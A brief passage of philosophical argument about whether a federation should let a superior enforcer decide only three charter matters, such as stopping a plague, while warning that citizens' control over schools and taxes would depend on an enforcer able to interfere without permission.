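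This objection does not rule out a more limited use of the argument. The federation could value good decisions above control only for the three acts, and put control first in everything else. Citizens would lose very little self-government by letting a superior decide how to stop a plague that would kill everybody, and somewhat more by letting it decide about irreversible technologies. But the most serious loss would be in matters outside the charter, such as schools and taxes, because citizens' power to decide them would depend on an enforcer that could interfere at any time, even though it had no permission to.
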